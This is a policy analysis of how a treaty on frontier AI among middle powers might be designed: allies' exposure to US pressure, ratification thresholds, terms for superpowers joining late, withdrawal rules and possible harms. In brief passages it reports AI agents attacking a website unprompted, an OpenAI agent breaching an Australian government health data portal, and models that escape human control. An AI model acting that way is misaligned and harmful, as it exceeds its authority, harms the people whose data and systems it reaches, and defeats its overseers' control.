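**Japan** has nuclear-armed China, Russia and North Korea as neighbours, and its relations with China are at their worst in years. It has still refused some American requests. In October 2025 Sanae Takaichi reportedly told Trump that it would be difficult to stop buying Russian gas. Japan also belongs to the International Criminal Court, but has defended it cautiously. It did not join 79 states in a February 2025 statement against American sanctions on the court, but has since joined seven other governments in a statement supporting the court.

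Japan left the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit more doubtful about American support. Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, while Takaichi received a low-key welcome. An unnamed senior Japanese official said afterwards Japan had "no choice but to live by its own strength as a middle power", according to Prothom Alo's *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves*. On the same trip, Takaichi sought critical minerals in Manila and agreed to work more closely with South Korea on energy and supply chains.

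Doubts about American protection could draw Japan towards an AI coalition, but they could also make it more careful, since a government that fears losing that protection has a reason not to risk it. Japan would probably help write shared safety tests but leave any confrontation with Washington to others.

**South Korea** has a similar need for protection, and tariffs on its cars would hurt it badly. Still, it declined to send weapons directly to Ukraine when the United States wanted more military aid. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers, including foreign ones, to take safety measures for the largest models, though the government has promised a grace period before it fines anyone. South Korea could probably accept a treaty that matched this law, but its 2025 promise on digital rules gives the United States grounds to complain about anything that seems aimed at American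 companies.

**Canada** has the most to lose economically, but it refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in September 2025 it recognised a Palestinian state after Trump had warned that this would make a trade deal very hard. Mark Carney has since tried to expand trade with other countries. In Shenzhen he agreed with Xi to extend a tariff deal through 2028, and Canadian companies have gained better access to EU public contracts, according to Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026). These arrangements don't come close to replacing the American market.

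Carney may also be willing to let Washington lead. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led AI coalition over lunch at the G7 summit. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, relaying CNBC, cites two unnamed people who said Carney agreed the United States could lead one. His office did not immediately comment, and the lunch produced no commitments. If the account is right, Carney accepted American leadership three months before he signed the Call for Control. He may simply want rules from whoever will make them, in which case a draft that treated Washington as an opponent would suit Canada poorly.

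In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven countries, including Norway, Sweden and Finland, that supported it against his demand for Greenland. He withdrew the threat four days later, and Denmark kept Greenland. The episode suggests that a united group of allies can resist US pressure, even over something much larger than an AI rule, though defending a member's territory is a far stronger reason to stay united than inspecting data centres.

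Norway sells little to the United States, but Nvidia and Microsoft are among its state pension fund's largest holdings. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because the government feared the rules could force the fund to sell shares in large American technology companies. A treaty that slowed those companies down could cost Norwegians a lot of money even if Washington did nothing in response. Finland's main worry is its long border with Russia, which is why it joined NATO in 2023.

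France has the most freedom of the larger European states to go against American wishes, since it has its own nuclear weapons and an AI developer, Mistral. It has kept its tax on digital companies despite years of American threats. Germany refused to join the Iraq war and signed the Call, but its carmakers need American customers and its defence depends on American forces.

**Britain** kept its digital services tax, which led to the suspension of a technology agreement. Its AI Security Institute also depends on American companies letting it test their models. A column in The National reports a warning by the Labour MP Emily Darlington that Britain will get only the technology that American or Chinese suppliers want it to have. The column also claims that Anthropic refused the institute access to its latest model this summer. Anthropic's June statement says the institute helped to test Fable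 5's safeguards, so the claim is either mistaken or about a different model.

### When allies go ahead anyway

In 2015, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese-led lender, although the Obama administration had lobbied them not to. The others followed within weeks of Britain's announcement. Japan stayed out, and Canada joined two years later. More recently, Britain, Canada and France were among a dozen states that backed a ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank, according to The National. Most allies also joined the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, and many signed the Call for Control.

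In most of these cases, the allies could go against American wishes without giving up American protection. The landmine ban let them keep fighting alongside American troops, and the development bank had nothing to do with defence. The nuclear ban would have forced them to reject the weapons they relied on, and NATO members refused to join. The allies also found it easier to act together, because Washington could not easily punish them all.

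An AI treaty could contain obligations of both kinds:

| Obligation | How it would affect the United States | Likely response of allies |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports and safety tests | Very little, if members protect company secrets | Most would accept |
| Register large clusters and report training runs on members' territory | American companies would reveal some of their activity | Most would accept |
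| Require safety audits before any company can sell a model | Higher costs for American developers | EU members might accept; Japan, South Korea and Canada would be more cautious |
| Stop training at American-owned data centres | Direct losses for American investors | Few would accept, except in emergencies |
| Withhold chips or impose an embargo | Serious damage to the American AI industry | Nearly all would avoid |
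| Restrict models that American forces use | Possible disruption of joint defence | NATO members, Japan and South Korea would avoid |

Washington would have little reason to object if members limited AI training by their own companies, since this would hold back competitors to OpenAI such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. The resistance would come instead from those companies, and from ministers who have promised to reduce their countries' dependence on American AI.

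Audits before sale are probably the strictest obligation that a large group of allies could accept. They would be easier to defend if the same tests applied to Chinese and American models and if the EU adopted them first. The EU already has most of the necessary legal powers and can absorb more retaliation than Canada can.

Drafters could also protect military cooperation explicitly. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in joint operations with non-members that still use the weapons. A similar article in an AI treaty would let Norwegian or Japanese forces keep working with American units that use prohibited models. Allied defence ministries would almost certainly ask for such an article, but it would leave much of the most dangerous military work outside the treaty.

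## When should the agreement take effect, and how could the superpowers join later?

An American ally that fears retaliation from Washington won't want to be one of only five countries bound by an AI treaty. Drafters can reassure it by having the treaty take effect only after enough other countries have ratified it, but the more ratifications they require, the longer everyone waits and the more influence reluctant governments gain. Drafters also have to decide how the United States or China could join years later, perhaps in a hurry after a serious accident.

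### What earlier treaties required

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 40 states | September 1997 | March 1999 | 17 months |
| Nuclear ban | 50 states | July 2017 | January 2021 | 42 months |
| Rome Statute | 60 states | July 1998 | July 2002 | 4 years |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 states | June 2023 | January 2026 | 31 months |
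| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 30 years so far |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |

No country can block a treaty that needs only a certain number of ratifications to take effect. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60 ratifications followed by a 120-day wait, as Karsu explains in *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. Governments had already spent nearly two decades on the talks, according to the research institute IISD. But a simple count does not take into account which countries have joined, so 60 states could bring an AI treaty into force without having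 one large AI data centre between them.

The nuclear test ban treaty can take effect only after 44 listed states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, a rule meant to ensure that the important countries joined. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty out of force, although more than 170 other states have ratified it.

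The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries producing a set share of the developed world's 1990 emissions had ratified it, which gave Russia a similar veto. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia about 17 per cent. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining countries without Russia made up only 47 per cent, which was too little. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Paris Agreement had a similar rule but took effect in under a year, mainly because the United States and China both wanted it.

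A middle-power AI treaty could not sensibly wait to take effect until its members host a set share of the world's compute. The United States hosts about 72 per cent, so a threshold above 28 per cent would give it a veto, and a lower one would guarantee very little coverage.

### Why a country would join

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, studied how treaties survive when nobody can force countries to obey them. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

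A simple version of his model has 20 identical countries. Restraint costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country would act alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 3. If *k* countries act together, each member gets:

3*k* − 10

In a treaty with three members, each would lose 1, but with a fourth member each would gain 2. If the treaty takes effect only with at least four members, each of the four has a good reason to stay, because the treaty would collapse without it and it would lose its gain of 2. A fifth country would give up 10 to increase its own benefit by only 3, so it does better by staying out and receiving 12 from the other four.

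Drafters could require all 20 countries to ratify, so that any refusal would stop the treaty, but this might not deter a country from refusing. Each country would gain 50 if all 20 joined. If one refused, the other 19 could still gain 47 each by going ahead, so they would probably change the rule, and the holdout could expect this. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing agreement can have many members only when full cooperation would bring little more than countries achieve separately.

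With frontier AI, staying out is even more attractive, because an outsider avoids the burden of restraint and may also overtake the countries that have stopped. If that advantage is worth another 5, joining would leave the fifth country worse off by 12 instead of 7. To change its decision, members would need to offer benefits or impose penalties worth more than 12. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions in this way.

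A rule that the treaty takes effect once enough middle powers join gives the United States no reason to join, since the treaty could take effect without American participation. The United States would have a stronger reason if its joining also brought limits on China. Even then, it would join only if it valued China's restraint more than its own chance of winning the AI race.

### The 20 per cent thresholds

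Amadori and his co-authors would bring their agreement into force once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. They think this is enough to put pressure on the superpowers and still achievable without either. The first signatories would not have to impose costly restrictions while they were too weak to achieve much.

The table below starts with the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, as listed by the President of Finland, then adds the most important missing countries one at a time. The figures are rounded and for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and population from the UN.

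| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's 20 launch countries | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| Plus Japan | 19.1% | 7.5% |
| Plus South Korea | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| Plus the other 19 EU members | 30.3% | 11.5% |
| Plus India | 33.9% | 29.3% |

The shares in the first row are about $18.1 trillion out of a world total of $117.2 trillion, and 496 million people out of 8.23 billion. The calculation generously counts every launch country as if it had ratified a treaty, but it leaves out the nine governments that signed later.

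Population is the harder condition to meet. With Japan and South Korea, the coalition would only just meet the GDP condition. It would still have only about 17 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices, so the treaty would have to specify which measure of GDP to use. Even with the whole EU, the coalition would be about 700 million people short of the population condition.

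India would fill that gap by itself. Together with Japan and the launch countries, it would bring the coalition to about 23 per cent of world GDP and 25 per cent of world population, even without South Korea or any other EU member. A coalition that couldn't recruit India might try Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which have a combined population of about 735 million. Adding those three along with Japan, South Korea and the entire EU would take the coalition just past the threshold.

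India would know how much the coalition needed it and could ask for a lot in return, such as guaranteed access to models or a share of members' compute. Like Japan and South Korea, India signed the Pax Silica declaration in November. The American official Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). If they did, trade penalties against the United States would be awkward for even more of the likely members.

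Drafters could lower the population threshold to 10 per cent, which the coalition would meet without India once the rest of the EU joined. But without India, the coalition would look more like a club of rich countries and would lose the large future market that gives India its influence over AI companies.

A threshold of 20 per cent of world GDP may well also be too low by Barrett's standard. The United States has about 26 per cent and China about 17 per cent. A coalition with a smaller economy than the United States, or than the two superpowers combined, might lose more from a trade conflict than it gained, and its members would then be better off if the agreement never took effect. A safer design would start incident reporting with perhaps ten countries and delay trade penalties until the coalition was much larger.

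### Terms for joining late

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, combined a high threshold with an early start. It was to take full effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had accepted two protocols. But any state could waive these conditions for itself, and by 1969 the treaty was in force among 11 states. Brazil ratified without a waiver, so it took on its full obligations only in 1994.

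In one of the protocols, the nuclear powers promised to respect the zone and not to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all ratified it by 1979. This is an encouraging precedent for getting great powers to accept a text that others wrote, though the protocol let them keep their weapons. A similar AI protocol might commit the United States and China to sharing incident reports and not obstructing inspections in member countries. They would probably accept these terms much more readily than a limit on training AI at home.

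A limit on one superpower's AI training could depend on whether the other accepted the same limit. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. An AI treaty could similarly let an American cap take effect when China accepted the same cap and allowed inspectors in. The two countries could join the treaty together, as they did with the Paris Agreement in September 2016. But either could keep the other free of the cap by staying out.

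Separate protocols would let a superpower accept part of the system first. A state can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting any two of its protocols, so the United States could take part in it while rejecting a total landmine ban. An AI treaty could put incident reporting, model testing and training limits in different protocols. But if members could choose freely, most might accept only the first two, leaving few bound by the training limits.

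Observer status would require even less of the superpowers. The United States attended the International Criminal Court's 2010 review conference as an observer and argued for limits on prosecutions for aggression. Members exempted nationals of non-parties from these prosecutions, so an observer can gain something without accepting any duties. Observers to an AI treaty could attend debates on standards, but members should not let them see confidential reports about a rival's companies.

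States can also apply parts of a treaty before it is in force. The nuclear test ban's preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Members of an AI treaty could similarly set up a secure reporting system and train inspectors while they waited for ratifications.

Newcomers may also want to change the text. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the members that accept it, so a large country could end up with different obligations from everyone else. Members could avoid this by allowing a two-thirds majority to change technical limits for all members. The United States would probably not accept being outvoted on the size of its training runs, so these changes might also require its separate consent.

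Rewriting a treaty to attract the United States doesn't always work. The Reagan administration objected to the seabed-mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Other governments largely rewrote those rules in 1994, and most industrial countries joined. The United States signed the revised rules but has never ratified them or the convention. Before making large concessions to a superpower, members of an AI treaty should therefore ask it to start reporting incidents or admitting inspectors.

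Some drafters would attract countries by making membership valuable rather than by making the rules easier. *Article I*, part of a draft treaty published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only members own or operate AI chips. This might persuade a country with few chips to join, but a middle-power coalition could not stop American companies from using the chips they already own.

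### Getting past the US Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. In 2012, the convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed with 61 votes for and 38 against, although it drew heavily on American law.

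Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. This requires a majority in each house. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, which is still fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty.

The US president can accept some agreements alone. Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement this way, partly because it let each country choose its own emissions target. Donald Trump later withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. AI companies would find it hard to plan around limits that came and went with each election, and China would have little reason to trust them.

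Existing American law can make the president's decision more secure. In 2013, the Obama administration joined a treaty on mercury pollution without asking the Senate because the United States could meet the treaty's obligations under existing law. If Congress required AI companies to test their models and report incidents, a president could likewise accept the same duties internationally. A cap on training would be much harder to base on existing law, which is another reason to put it in a separate protocol.

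China's procedure is less of an obstacle. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party leadership wants.

### Leaving and expiry

If the agreement did not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would normally bar a member from leaving unless the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. Governments would hesitate to accept limits on a fast-changing technology without a clearer right to leave.

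In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit rules of eight treaty regimes. None specified what its members would have to achieve before the whole treaty ended. Most dealt with a member that wanted to leave early. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months and keeps a member bound until the end of any armed conflict it is fighting.

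Finke recommends an initial five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely speed up. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

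Finke prefers this to a simple expiry date because the passing of a date is easy to verify but is little evidence that AI has become safer. Developers could also use the last years of the limit to prepare for a rapid expansion. He would rather measure progress in AI safety directly, but governments don't yet agree on how to do that.

He would also let a member leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

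This reasoning doesn't fit a middle-power treaty very well. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China are members and that outsiders are far behind. In a treaty without the superpowers, the outsiders would be ahead from the start. If their progress counted as an extraordinary event, members could give notice of withdrawal almost immediately. A member could not easily rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw, because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention excludes changes that the parties foresaw.

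A middle-power treaty would need narrower grounds for leaving, such as an armed attack or a serious threat to a member's security that the other members could not relieve. One member's departure should not end the treaty for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 ended the limits for every party two years later.

The five-year term should start again for a superpower when it joins. Otherwise, if the United States joined in the fourth year, its training limit could expire after only one year.

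### After an incident

In September, Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A disaster might change his mind or persuade his successor. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, within weeks of a nerve-gas attack near Damascus that killed hundreds of people, and applied it at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days. But the United States was threatening Syria with military action, and nobody could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

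Suppose that an AI system caused many deaths and an American president wanted to stop the most dangerous training, but only if China did the same. A treaty that was ready for this could let both countries join in stages:

1. **In the first days,** both would join the incident-reporting protocol, and members would suspend any trade penalties against them.
2. **Within weeks,** both would halt training above an agreed size on the same day, with inspectors from countries that each of them accepted.
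3. **Over the following year,** they would negotiate a longer limit with the existing members, while Congress and China's Standing Committee considered the necessary laws.
4. **At a fixed deadline,** the halt would end for both if either had failed to approve the longer limit.

The second stage would be the hardest. The US president would need legal authority to stop companies' training runs, possibly under emergency powers, and inspectors would need access to secret data centres in both the United States and China. Trained inspectors and methods already tested in Norway or Canada could save months.

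The United States and China would also want a say in how the system was run. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. An AI treaty could do the same for the countries with the most compute, and leave two seats empty until the superpowers joined. The middle powers would then have to give up some control over a system they had built.

Even a well-designed draft might not become the final treaty. In 1958, Ireland proposed measures at the UN against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade later. The Jakarta Post reported that American and Chinese officials were already discussing a channel for AI concerns in September 2026. They might therefore prefer to negotiate with each other first. Middle powers could still influence that deal if their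 rules for reporting and inspection were the only ones anyone had tried.

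## Could an agreement without the superpowers make AI governance worse?

A middle-power treaty could do harm even if it never bound the United States or China. It could hold back its members' developers, take up the time of scarce experts and cause members to lose access to American models. It could also deepen the split between rival groups of states or disrupt talks between Washington and Beijing. The main alternative is to keep a superpower in the negotiations, as governments did when they wrote the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

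### Slowing the wrong developers

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anyone who accepts this could object to a middle-power treaty on similar grounds. If members capped the size of training runs, Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France would have to comply, while OpenAI and its Chinese rivals would not. Even more frontier work would then happen under governments that had refused the treaty's limits.

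That share could not grow much, though, because members do so little of the work. Mistral already lags behind its American and Chinese competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). A cap would hardly change who leads the world in AI, but it would matter a great deal to European governments that hope Mistral will reduce their dependence on the United States. EU leaders put "AI sovereignty" on the agenda of their Dublin summit on 13 November, and Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, was due to join them.

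A testing rule for every model sold in member countries would avoid most of this harm, since OpenAI would face the same tests as Mistral. But a fixed testing cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the tests cost €20 million a year, a developer with €50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while one with €500 million would spend 4 per cent. Members could pay for smaller developers' tests, or exempt models that are too weak to be dangerous.

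### Years of talks and false comfort

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the Call for Control by warning against time-consuming sham solutions. He thinks politicians have misunderstood the problem, and that society is losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable for harm. According to cash.ch, he told reporters that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

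He is probably right about how long a treaty would take, but existing law has gaps that better enforcement cannot close. Some people, including the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, think the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover models that are not yet on sale, though the European Commission disputes this for models that escape. Hacking laws usually require someone to have intended the break-in, which would be hard to prove if a company's AI agents attacked a website without being told to.

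Huijts points out that AI companies that coordinate the pace of development could breach EU competition law, particularly if their agreement restricts innovation or keeps out new competitors. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible. Companies that merely obey a legal limit would not have this problem, so having governments write the rule has some advantage.

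Governments can also enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones. The European Commission's AI Office investigates companies, while foreign ministries do most of the negotiating. The main conflict between the two jobs is that both need technical experts, who are scarce in small countries.

The risk that an agreement gives false comfort is harder to avoid. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh uses the term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but works mostly as a signal, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments that sign such a treaty improve their reputations without having to change much at home.

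The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a more serious warning that a treaty can give false assurance. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. An AI treaty among middle powers could mislead people even if every member complied, because the danger could still grow in the United States and China. Members could reduce this risk by publishing each year the share of frontier compute that their rules cover. A small share would be embarrassing, but it would make it harder for ministers to present the treaty as complete protection.

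### China's organisation and the risk of rival blocs

China has already founded its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025 and discussed it at a round table with representatives of more than 30 countries, including Germany and South Korea, according to InfoCom. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

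*29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders of WAICO. Arab 48, citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports 10 African and 12 Asian members. The agreement commits WAICO to safe, fair and beneficial AI and to cooperation on global governance. Neither account suggests that the agreement limits training or provides for inspections.

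Chatham House warns that badly handled efforts to connect different countries' AI rules could cause further fragmentation. It cites a UN scientific panel's finding that more than 40 types of AI governance instrument already exist. A middle-power treaty could add a third bloc, with its own tests and paperwork, to WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Trade penalties would worsen the fragmentation. Indonesia and Brazil could help a coalition reach its population threshold without India, but as founders of WAICO they would be reluctant to punish China.

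Still, the Call for Control did not cause this division, because WAICO's founders signed their agreement two months before Norway and Finland launched the Call. Kazakhstan signed both texts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who endorsed the Call, also attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Countries can belong to both groups as long as neither requires them to act against the other.

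Small coalitions may even reduce fragmentation. Liu recommends "functional equivalence", in which countries keep different rules but check that these provide the same level of safety. At the UN's AI talks in Geneva in July, Costa Rica suggested that coalitions agree on basic compatibility by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. Neither proposal would force a government to choose between the United States and China.

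The landmine and cluster munition talks suggest different answers. After the Ottawa Process produced a stricter landmine treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), China ratified the CCW's weaker landmine rules in 1998 and the United States did so in 1999, so the stricter treaty evidently didn't stop them from accepting some limits. But in 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 countries, many of them members of the stricter 2008 convention, opposed it because they feared it would legitimise newer weapons, and the talks failed. Members of an AI treaty might similarly block a weaker agreement that the superpowers were willing to accept.

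### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. But Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

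Progress since then has been slow. In November, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

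Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

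The AI talks between the United States and China are fragile enough for another treaty to disrupt them. Under the plan by Amadori and his co-authors, members would isolate the United States if China joined first, and Washington could easily conclude that the treaty served Chinese interests. It might then stop discussing AI with Beijing, or demand that its allies leave the treaty before the talks continued.

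A milder treaty would be unlikely to have this effect, partly because the superpowers are discussing so little. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. The main obstacle is the superpowers' competition with each other, which would exist without any middle-power treaty.

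The nuclear ban also offers a little reassuring evidence. The United States and Russia opposed it but extended their own treaty on strategic weapons on 3 February 2021, 12 days after the ban took effect.

Middle powers might even help the United States and China with their incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Canada and Singapore had already tested a reporting threshold, American and Chinese officials could copy it without joining the middle powers' agreement.

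### Losing access to models and information

American companies could respond to a treaty by giving its members less access to their models. Members could require access to models on sale in their countries, but they would have much less power over unreleased models kept in the United States. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved models in testing, so members could lose access to the systems they most needed to examine.

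Countries can lose access even if they stay out of a treaty, as allies did when Anthropic's models were cut off for two weeks in June. But a dispute over a treaty could last much longer, and members that had provoked it would be less likely to get a quick exception. They should therefore get some assurance of continued access before promising to withhold chips or close data centres.

Incident reporting would be less risky, because members have their own information to share. VOA reported that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The planned channel between the United States and China is bilateral, so other countries will not automatically receive its warnings. Australia could use a shared reporting scheme to tell Norway or Canada about an attack it had suffered, even if neither superpower joined.

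### Which harms depend on the text

Any treaty would take up some experts' time and could make people feel safer than they are. The other harms depend heavily on what members agree to do. The ratings below are rough judgements for a treaty without either superpower.

| Possible harm | Ban on large training runs | Tests before models go on sale | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' developers fall behind | Likely | Slight, mainly for small companies | Very unlikely |
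| Experts have less time for existing law | Likely | Some, though regulators could reuse the tests | Some, mostly at the start |
| People overestimate their protection | Likely | Likely for unreleased models | Possible if companies don't report |
| Rival blocs harden | Likely with trade penalties | Possible if tests are incompatible | Unlikely |
| US-China talks suffer | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
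| Members lose access to models | Likely with trade penalties | Possible | Unlikely |

A ban is therefore the riskiest choice for a coalition without the superpowers, but it is the only one of the three meant to stop the most dangerous work. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may reasonably accept all the harms in the table for even a small chance of preventing that. Incident reporting is the safest option, but it would not prevent any training runs.

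### What happened when the United States stayed in the room

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. From 2022 to 2024, its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China. The convention therefore shows what can happen when one superpower helps write an agreement, though it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than frontier AI.

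The negotiators weakened the text considerably. An early draft published in 2023 covered both governments and companies and excluded only national defence. The United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to include companies, but the European Commission resisted. The final Article 3 applies the full rules to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a government must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

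Three parties have declared how they will cover companies under the convention, according to the Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The same treaty provision can therefore have quite different effects in different countries.

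The final text also lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. Others besides the United States wanted this exclusion, and the EU's AI Act has a similar one. Another exception covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception would probably leave most training of frontier models outside the convention.

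These concessions won signatures but very few ratifications. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Norway and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua, and the EU completed it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

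The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general. Even if the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention could not bind anyone before April 2027.

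The United States therefore got a weaker text but is not bound by it. The Biden administration signed the convention, but Trump now opposes all global AI rules. This supports the view that drafters should not give up much for an American signature.

But middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Britain and Norway have not ratified the convention either, though they don't need American permission to do so. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada signed both the convention and the Call for Control. If those four ratified, the convention would have the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, because the EU has already ratified. The convention would do little about frontier AI, but ratifying it would show that these governments are willing to be legally bound by what they sign. Portfolio suggests that some may hesitate because the convention's members would then start to meet, interpret the text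 and monitor how each government applies it.

### A text ready for a crisis

The best argument for drafting early is that governments may suddenly want rules after a disaster and have no time to write them. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, governments could adopt two treaties quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Few people had shown much interest in making the guidelines binding before the accident. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaties on the day they opened for signature.

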